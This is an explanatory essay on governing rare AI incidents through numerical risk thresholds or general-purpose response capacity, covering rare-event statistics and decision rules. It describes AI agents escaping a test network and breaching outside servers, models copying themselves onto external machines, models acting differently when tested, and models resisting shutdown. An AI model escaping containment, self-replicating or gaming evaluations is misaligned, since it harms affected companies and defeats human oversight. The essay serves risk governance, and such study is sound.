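# Hazard-agnostic backstops and numerical risk thresholds for rare AI incidents

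## The two approaches and the choice between them

Numerical risk thresholds and hazard-agnostic backstops are two ways to govern a technology's tail risk, the risk of very unlikely and very severe outcomes. A numerical risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period, such as one chance in 10,000 per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A hazard-agnostic backstop is a capacity to respond, designed around the harm to be stopped or the function to be restored, whatever the cause. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used numerical limits for decades, and emergency planners have long relied on general-purpose response. Researchers now propose both for advanced AI. Most actual regimes combine the two, so the practical question is how much to rely on each.

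### One incident under two regimes

Suppose a developer is testing how well a group of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out computer tasks with little supervision, can find software flaws. The agents are meant to stay inside a sealed test network, but some get out, pick up a login key that an engineer left in a configuration file, and use it to enter an outside company's servers. From there they reach two of that company's customers. The developer had not put this on any list of risks. The case is invented, but real incidents in 2026 closely resembled it.

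Under a numerical regime, most of the work is in estimating the risk, which the developer must do before comparing it with the limit. The standard tool is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the sequences of events that could end in the harm and multiply the probabilities of the steps in each one. In a hypothetical case, a regulator has set the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year for AI-caused damage above $1 billion, and one hazard on the developer's list is theft of the model by criminals. The analysts estimate that there are ten serious break-in attempts a year, that 1 in 1,000 gets past the access controls, and that monitoring misses 1 in 100 of those. They assume that an undetected theft always leads to the harm. The estimated risk from theft is therefore 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000 per year. This already equals the limit, so any risk from another hazard would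 put the developer over it.

So the developer has to tighten something. It might restrict outgoing traffic from its data centre, which would make the model harder to steal and, by luck, also contain the agents. The estimate doesn't include the risk of the agents getting out on their own, so it would have been the same even if the test network had been very insecure. Once the agents are out, the limit has no further effect until somebody revises the estimate.

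The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one in ten successful break-ins goes through an administrator's account that also lets the intruder switch off the monitoring, monitoring misses about 11% of thefts instead of 1%, and the risk rises to roughly 1 in 900 per year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards.

Under a regime built on backstops, the test might well have gone ahead unchanged, but people could have responded on the day without knowing why the agents left. The outside company's security staff would notice odd logins and have a number to call. A duty officer at the developer would use their authority to stop every running agent without convening a meeting. Engineers would revoke every credential that the test network could have reached, including those they had no reason to suspect. The outside company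 would cut off the affected servers and restore them from backups, as its staff had practised.

This regime has weak points too. The response never starts if nobody notices the logins, and the duty officer is too late if the damage takes only four minutes. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early incident-response framework for advanced AI models, therefore pointed to automatic mechanisms in other fields, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets and the automated shutdown of nuclear reactors. It also raised the then-hypothetical possibility that a model could copy itself to outside machines, where the developer would probably have no control over the copies and a halt order would do little to stop them.

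### Risk thresholds and the things people confuse with them

A usable risk threshold needs three numbers: a probability, a severity and a period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define the concept by likelihood and severity alone, but their examples also include a period. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such figures, many industries require operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

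The period a risk threshold covers matters because small risks accumulate. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year comes to about 1 in 330 over thirty years. Risks also accumulate across developers, so a limit per developer is a different policy from a limit for the industry, even if the number is the same. If twenty developers each independently run a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the industry runs a risk of about 1 in 500 per year.

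Most thresholds now used for AI are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger set safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. These thresholds usually have no probability attached. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model and how well society has prepared. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. The two terms are easily confused. In its 2023 framework, for example, OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do.

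Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is a cruder measure. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and their providers take on extra duties. A compute threshold can pick out models for closer scrutiny, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds the "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. The 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. This agreement supports thresholds less than it may appear to, because the survey did not include a direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and some participants volunteered doubts that they were.

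An escalation trigger is even easier to mistake for a risk threshold, because it often contains a number. It is a pre-agreed observation that obliges someone to notify, investigate or act. The EU's digital resilience rules for financial firms use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. These figures measure an incident that has already happened, whereas a risk threshold limits the probability of a future one. Other triggers require no count or injury, and a lapsed safeguard can be enough. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a US nuclear utility that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment structure had been non-functional for eight hours.

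Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, want to apply the same logic to AI. Their framework calls for immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm, when a model assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone extracts a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or when the developer loses control of a model. In the opening case, this trigger would apply as soon as the developer learned that the agents had left the test network, before anyone had assessed the damage.

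### How general a backstop can be

The response in the opening case drew on the main kinds of AI backstop: authority to halt a system, notification channels, revocation of credentials, isolation of affected services and tested recovery. A standing team that can operate all of them is also a backstop, since people who first meet during an emergency waste hours. Some similar protections are built into the design beforehand. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists risk strategies that do not require probabilities, including building a system stronger than necessary, dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread, and making sure that it fails safely.

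Nuclear engineers make a related distinction between the events they build a plant to withstand, called the "design basis", and anything worse, which is "beyond design basis". The US industry prepares for those worse events with FLEX, its "diverse and flexible coping strategies", which rely partly on portable pumps and generators.

The older term in emergency planning is "all-hazards", which the US federal disaster agency, FEMA, used in the title of its *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996). According to Government Technology's *All-Hazards Doesn't Mean Plan for Everything*, the approach assumes that most disasters call for the same core functions, such as warning, evacuation and sheltering, and that responders will handle these in much the same way each time. The term has never meant planning for every conceivable disaster. A history of the field in Domestic Preparedness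 places the label "hazard-agnostic" after all-hazards planning and associates it with adaptable staff and attention to what different threats have in common.

Plans can be more or less hazard-agnostic. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) combines annexes on functions with annexes on particular hazards, including floods, pandemics, dam failures and cyber incidents. AI backstops are also agnostic only to a degree. Revoking credentials works against a human thief, a runaway agent or a careless contractor, but it does nothing about a toxin recipe that a chatbot has already given out.

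Planners can identify the functions a responder needs through capability-based planning, which works out what the responder must be able to do from a wide set of scenarios instead of the likeliest one. ("Capability" here refers to the responder's abilities, not the AI's as in "capability threshold".) Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) have piloted the method on a small scale. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government does not need the probability of this event to ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal power would let that agency shut the machines down. If nobody can answer, the government has found a gap. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies what to hold in readiness but not when to invest in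 it.

Using a backstop can also do damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) stresses that containing an AI system may require restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which itself harms people. It argues that a society that can withstand such a shutdown is safer partly because its leaders will be more willing to order one.

### Rare, novel and poorly modelled

People often describe serious AI incidents as "unprecedented" and leave it there. The word covers three difficulties that can occur separately.

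Rare events leave few observations, but they may still be well understood. Large asteroid strikes are extremely rare, yet astronomers can calculate orbits with great precision. The record for AI is short and contains few incidents, and a few years without one are compatible with a wide range of underlying risks.

Novelty is a different problem, because a novel event is not on the analysts' list of hazards. The modelled share is the fraction of total risk that comes from hazards someone has identified and analysed. The total risk equals the calculated risk divided by the modelled share. If a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year from a list that covers only a tenth of the total risk, the total is 1 in 10,000 per year. The analysis gives no value for the modelled share, because the hazards that would lower it are the ones the analysts left out, and more careful arithmetic on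 the listed hazards does not help.

A hazard can also be widely recognised but poorly modelled, meaning that nobody understands well enough how its causes produce the harm. Two competent teams may then reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, even with the same evidence. Koessler and colleagues say that a model of AI risk should ideally include every pathway from risk factor to harm, which is particularly hard for a general-purpose technology. They suggest starting with a few key scenarios. This is sensible, but it means the modelled share will be below one.

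The agents in the opening case present all three difficulties together. Parties facing all three are usually in what planners call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Even perfect forecasts would not settle disagreements about values. Two governments could accept the same estimate of what a shutdown would prevent and still disagree about whether preventing it was worth a week without online banking.

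Planners usually "predict-then-act", meaning they make a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. This approach went wrong with the Channel Tunnel between England and France. Most of the traffic studies left out low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not carried the number of passengers the studies had predicted. The alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", begins with actions that look tolerable in many futures. Planners then watch agreed signposts and change course when one appears. Robust decision making (RDM) is a formal version in which analysts test policies across many possible futures to find those that do acceptably in most, without first agreeing on probabilities.

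Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty predict-then-act leads either to gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on assumptions, or to overconfidence, because they agree on wrong ones. A numerical risk threshold leans towards predict-then-act, since applying it requires an estimate. Capability thresholds lean less that way. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as tripwires, where a developer commits to a safeguard if a test reveals a given ability, without having to forecast when that will happen.

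### What each side claims

Advocates of numerical thresholds hold that society should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and that developers should have to show they stay below that level before they proceed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces this "affirmative safety" principle to nuclear regulation. A preset limit makes it harder for a company to look at its own results and declare them acceptable. It also lets regulators compare cyber and biological risks in the same units.

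Advocates of backstops hold that prevention will sometimes fail, and that the worst failures may be ones nobody listed in advance. They therefore argue that governments and developers should build ways to detect, stop and recover from harm. In their view, governments and developers can do this even while they disagree about how likely the harm is.

Few of the people making these arguments want only one approach. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them, as long as the risk estimates remain unreliable. Mengesha accepts that spending on prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, and sees the disagreement as being about whether additional effort does more good in preventing incidents or in preparing for the ones that happen anyway.

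## Statistical limits on proving that an event is very unlikely

A developer that must keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 per year has to show that it does. The most natural evidence is a record of years of operation without the accident. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record proves, and for rare events it proves very little. Other kinds of evidence can prove more, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to check for AI.

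### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. If n trials pass without the event, analysts set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance drops to a chosen level, usually 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 2.996, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

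This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or have not yet had a disaster themselves. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can exclude a death rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 200. This means that if the true rate were above 1 in 100, 300 operations would pass without a death at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 100 need not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the first operation.

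For a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, a trial is one system running for one year, and 3/n = 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000 system-years without an event. A single event raises the requirement to about 47,000 system-years. If twenty developers each count as one system, they would need to run for 1,500 years without an event to reach 30,000. Five event-free years from all twenty would give 100 system-years, which puts an upper bound of 3% per year on the risk, or 300 times the limit, even if the true risk is far lower.

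Counting each customer's copy of a model as a separate system reduces the calendar time needed only if the limit applies to the risk per customer. If 60,000 customers each run a model for six months without an accident, the record covers 30,000 system-years and supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for each customer. At that rate, 60,000 customers would have about six accidents a year in total. If the limit covers everything the developer deploys, the whole fleet is one system and the developer still needs 30,000 years of calendar time.

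### Systems that change before the evidence arrives

Thirty thousand years would be impractical even for a system that stayed the same, and AI systems change often. Developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and in between they change the tools a model can use, the instructions it runs under and the people who have access to it. Each change starts a new series of trials with a new p. A system that its developer replaces every six months has at most six accident-free months per version, which, taken alone, are compatible with a rate of six accidents a year.

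Some of a system's old record still counts after a change, but how much depends on how sure one is that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found this a problem even for ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can add any amount of unreliability, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. They also warned that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Retraining a language model is a much bigger change than fixing a bug, and users keep using the model in new environments.

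### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Littlewood and Strigini considered targets such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They concluded that an observer who has no prior opinion about a program, and who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of its surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion hours require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A favourable prior opinion can shorten the test, but most of the confidence must then come from that opinion. With a target of a million hours and a test of a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the program will meet the target.

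Debugging has diminishing returns. In one set of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A good track record with earlier products is also weak evidence. If a development method has met its target in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the target in the next project.

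Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

They then looked at redundancy, which engineers had long used to get very reliable hardware out of ordinary parts. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, the system uses the majority output, and each version fails once in a million runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently. If they don't, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing can't establish independence, because joint failures that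 are common enough to invalidate the calculation may still be too rare to observe. Researchers did observe them in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, where 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one version is probably hard for the others. A developer that uses one language model to monitor another, trained on much of the same text, should likewise expect the two to fail together more often than if they were independent.

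In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and thought its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but one can still doubt the simulation and whatever decides that an output was correct. AI adds a further doubt, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, because it depends on the system and the evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Small, stable programs are the best candidates, and large AI models are neither small nor stable.

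### When the calculation itself may be wrong

If testing cannot produce the number, analysts can calculate it from a model of how the accident would happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is conditional on the argument behind it. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then:

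P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event X if the report's argument A is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk in that case. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, and its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The flawed case then adds more to the total than the sound case if the risk given a flaw exceeds about one in a million. Ord and colleagues set the risk given a flaw at one in a thousand for illustration, which makes the total just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

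If anything, one in a thousand understates the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. One influential analysis put the risk that the collider would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would mean a 0.3% chance of error overall. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap that the experts had missed. The argument relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark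 and Bostrom arrived at an even lower risk.

When the report's estimate is a middling probability, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Independent arguments can reduce this doubt, though they never remove it. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed.

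For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same chance of a flaw matters less because the calculated risk is larger. But analyses of AI are much less mature than those in particle physics. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the analysis missed an important route to harm, in which case the risk is 1 in 500. The total risk is then about 1 in 4,800 per year, more than twice the limit. This is another form of the problem of the modelled share, because "not A" includes every hazard missing from the list.

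### Averages that do not settle

The size of the losses causes a separate problem. Adult heights have a thin tail, so after a thousand measurements, one very tall person barely changes the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer.

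If m = $1 million and α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. A thousand incidents would typically average about $9 million, but there is a 1% chance that one of them costs $100 billion or more, which alone would add at least $100 million to the average. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the sample average tends to rise as the record gets longer. When α is slightly above 1, the distribution has a finite average, but the sample average approaches it extremely slowly. At α = 1.1, halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many incidents, compared with four times as many for a thin-tailed quantity.

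A threshold on the probability of a loss above $1 billion avoids the infinite average because it depends only on how often losses exceed that amount, but it leaves out how far they exceed it. With α = 1, one in ten of the losses above $1 billion also exceeds $10 billion, and with α = 3, only one in a thousand does. Two technologies could meet the same threshold and differ this much. The record of serious AI incidents is too short to show which value of α describes them better. There is some reason to suspect a heavy tail, because a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once.

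### Getting by with less evidence

Engineers often avoid the 30,000-year wait by breaking a rare event into more common steps, as probabilistic risk assessment does. If one attack a year has to get past four safeguards, and each safeguard fails one time in ten, the accident rate is 1 in 10,000 per year. About 30 tests without a failure are enough to put an upper limit of 1 in 10 on a safeguard's failure rate, so about 120 tests across the four safeguards replace 30,000 years of observation.

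This method assumes that the list of routes is complete and that engineers test each safeguard in the state it would be in after the earlier ones failed. AI meets these conditions only in part. A developer can easily measure how often a filter stops a known type of request, but attackers look for requests that get through, and an agent may take a route that isn't on the list. The method can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level.

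Near misses are more common than disasters, but counting them does not by itself lower the limit on the disaster rate. Suppose a developer records m near misses and no disasters in T years. Near misses occur at a rate of m/T, and by the rule of three, the share that turn into disasters is below about 3/m. Multiplying the two cancels m and gives a limit of 3/T on the disaster rate, the same as the limit from T years without a disaster. Near-miss counts help only if other evidence, such as an engineering analysis of the safeguards that remained, gives a better estimate of that share.

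That share also has to stay stable as the system changes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, would use the trend in "disengagements", where a human takes over from a self-driving car, for planning but not for safety claims, because fewer takeovers could mean a better car or a less attentive driver. The records also need detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. Such logs can lead analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. An AI developer's tally of "blocked actions" would have the same defect if it mixed harmless mistakes with attempted break-ins. Near misses are more useful for catching a bad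 estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a risk model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can check whether those occur at the predicted rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes use of what engineers know before testing begins. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete probability distribution over the possible accident rates, and with no accidents on record, the answer depends heavily on which one the analyst picks. Zhao and colleagues ask for less: a confidence θ that the system meets a strict engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot go. Many distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a looser limit p is at least:

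θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In their example, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. An analyst who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. For an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, the same formula requires about 7,500 incident-free system-years for the analyst who is 90% sure and 52,000 for the one who is 10% sure. An analyst who is already more than 95% sure needs hardly any testing, so the safety claim then depends mostly on the basis for that confidence.

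For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A physical switch that cuts a data centre off from the internet might serve the same purpose for AI, but the model's own behaviour cannot as long as nobody knows how to verify it. Updates also require more test driving. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an analyst who is 99% sure that the new one is no worse needs about 19 million more. An analyst who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

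Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend candid estimates over deliberately cautious ones, because a cautious bound may backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. Zhao and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that the worst-case assumption for one measure of reliability can be too optimistic for another, so the analyst has to work out the worst case separately for each measure.

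Physical limits on losses address the heavy tail, because losses with an upper limit have a finite average. A chemical plant, for example, cannot release more chlorine than it stores. But the limit has to be low to be of much use. In the earlier example with α = 1, a limit of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, gives an average loss of about $19 million. Nearly two-thirds of that average comes from losses above $1 billion, which only one incident in a thousand reaches. An AI system that runs a single warehouse and has no network connection has a low limit on the losses it can cause, but there is no obvious limit for an agent with internet access and thousands of users.

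### What an unverifiable number is good for

Littlewood and Strigini thought that targets could be meaningful even when they couldn't be verified. One failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, which is a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many. Targets like this help designers decide how much protection to build and where to put it. They can also discourage reliance on a component whose reliability nobody can vouch for. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so anyone who needed better had to add separate safety mechanisms. The more general principle is *design for validation*, which means building a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody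 can determine accurately.

Rough numbers also have a place in public decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* points out that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use imprecise and contested expert probabilities.

A compliance test must separate developers that meet the limit from those that do not. A developer exactly at a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without an incident, and a developer at ten times the limit has a 99% chance. An inspector could not tell them apart from ten years of records. The inspector could check the developers' calculations instead, but the arguments behind them may share the same undiscovered flaw. Such a limit can therefore inform design but cannot serve as a compliance test.

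Regulators can still test compliance with less demanding numerical thresholds if these apply to events frequent enough to be counted. If a developer's emergency shutdown works in all 300 of 300 drills, its failure rate is below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, at least under the drill conditions. A regulator can attend the drills, vary the conditions without warning, and order a repeat whenever the system changes.

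## How decision theory justifies a choice without agreed probabilities

Years of accident-free operation cannot show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year, but governments and developers still have to decide how to spend their safety budgets. Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. It includes several rules for people who cannot agree on probabilities, and different rules can lead to different choices on the same evidence.

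*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. The decision-maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, then discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Almost all researchers accept that step, but they agree much less about how to choose among the remaining actions, because the best one usually depends on the state.

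### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on AI safety, and a serious incident would cost $100 billion if the government spent nothing. Under a policy called Prevent, it spends the whole sum on safeguards against the hazards on its list. These cut the average loss from listed hazards by 90% but don't reduce the loss from any others. Under Respond, it pays for a general response team that cuts the loss from any incident by 30%. Under Split, it spends half on safeguards and half on the team. The government funds the most useful safeguards first, so half the prevention money buys well over half the protection.

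The table gives average losses in billions of dollars. The figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of the policies, which is the same for all three.

| Policy | No incident | Listed hazard | Unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Respond | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Split | 0 | 30 | 85 |

The government cannot discard any of these options at the start, since each does better than each of the others in some future. It could discard a response team that cost the same but cut losses by only 20%.

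Under expected utility, the government multiplies each loss by its probability, adds up the results and picks the policy with the lowest total. One adviser puts the chance of an incident at 10% and thinks that a fifth of incidents would come from unlisted hazards. The expected losses are then $2.8 billion for Prevent, $4.1 billion for Split and $7.0 billion for Respond, so the government chooses Prevent. Another adviser also says 10% but thinks that four-fifths of incidents would come from unlisted hazards. The expected losses are then $8.2 billion for Prevent, $7.4 billion for Split and $7.0 billion for Respond, so the government chooses Respond. The advisers disagree only about the modelled share, which the first puts at 80% and the second at 20%.

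In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation called maxmin expected utility. The government works out each policy's expected loss under every probability estimate it takes seriously, and picks the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. With these two advisers it chooses Respond, whose largest expected loss is $7.0 billion. If the more pessimistic adviser had said that 70% of incidents would be unlisted, the government would have chosen Split, and at 50% it would have chosen Prevent. The choice therefore depends on how pessimistic an estimate can be before the government stops taking it seriously. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which deals with models that combine the climate and the economy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

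Minimax regret needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss any available policy would have produced in that future. Prevent has a regret of $30 billion if the hazard is unlisted, and Respond has a regret of $60 billion if it is listed. Split's regret never exceeds $20 billion, so the government chooses Split.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used this rule to rank climate policies across 100 model structures from the published literature. It used expected values for the uncertain parameters within each model and applied regret only across the models. An AI regulator could similarly use probabilities for password theft, where there are plenty of data, and regret for everything else.

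Regret also has a weakness, because a policy's score depends on which other policies are considered. Suppose someone adds a plan to run every AI system on isolated networks, which would cost an extra $20 billion in every future but prevent both kinds of incident. The largest regrets become $60 billion for Respond, $65 billion for Split and $80 billion for Prevent. Respond moves from last to first among the original three, although nothing about those policies has changed.

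Robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper and Bankes presented in a 2003 RAND book, is mainly a method for finding the conditions in which each policy fails, and less a rule for choosing one. Mengesha argues that this gets people to discuss which trade-offs they are willing to make. Even the small table shows why that discussion is unavoidable, because different standards favor different policies. If the government must never end up more than $25 billion worse off than necessary, only Split passes. If the country cannot absorb a loss above $80 billion, only Respond passes. Split exceeds that limit by just $5 billion, so an RDM analyst would probably try to improve its response half before rejecting it.

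All four rules require somebody to list the possible futures first, which is why Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as being about "known unknowns". The column for unlisted hazards is a catch-all, and its least reliable entry is the 70 for Respond. A government can measure how well its response team handles the incidents it rehearses, but the 70 assumes that the team would do equally well in an incident nobody has imagined.

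### Keeping the choice open

The rules so far treat the decision as final, but the government can often wait for more information. Economists call the value of being able to wait option value.

Suppose the government thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right. If it commits now, its best policy is Prevent, with an expected loss of $5.5 billion. If it can find out who is right before it commits the money, it will choose Prevent in one case and Respond in the other, for an expected loss of $4.9 billion. Finding out first is worth $0.6 billion, as long as the government gets the answer before the incident.

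Research that would reveal the modelled share is therefore worth paying for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar case qualitatively, arguing that governance cannot rest solely on probabilistic risk assessment and that better understanding is itself a regulatory safeguard. On this view, catastrophic loss of control deserves sustained study even if it is unlikely, as long as the uncertainty about it is more than trivial. This is a reasonable case for funding research, but it does little to help choose between Prevent and Respond.

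Some options have to be prepared in advance. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend keeping some alignment methods (techniques for making AI systems behave as intended) in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for instance, another training method that made resistance less likely would help a great deal. Developers could switch to it quickly only if someone had already done the research.

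Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) developed a detailed form of monitor-and-adapt planning called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners map out sequences of actions and estimate the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough. In the example, Split has a lower expected loss than Prevent once more than 57% of incidents are unlisted, and Respond has the lowest once the figure passes 73%. A government could begin with Prevent, track the proportion of serious near misses that come from unlisted hazards, and move money at those two points. This would work only if near misses and disasters have similar causes, and they may not.

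Pathways like this are hard to maintain. Mengesha warns that false alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed signals let harm build up. Without steady funding, monitoring decays into periodic check-ins. Companies also tend to resist written triggers because vagueness helps them in negotiations with regulators and competitors. One of Mengesha's suggestions is a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. Companies and governments that disagree about probabilities can still tell each other what they would do in a given situation. Mengesha thinks this matters because uncertainty about how others will respond discourages everyone from investing. In experiments where players had to pay jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe, cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was.

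### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general argument for relying on response. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) disagreed with the many people who had concluded from that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that society should take fewer risks with new technology. He contrasted anticipation, or preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, which he defined as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties afterwards.

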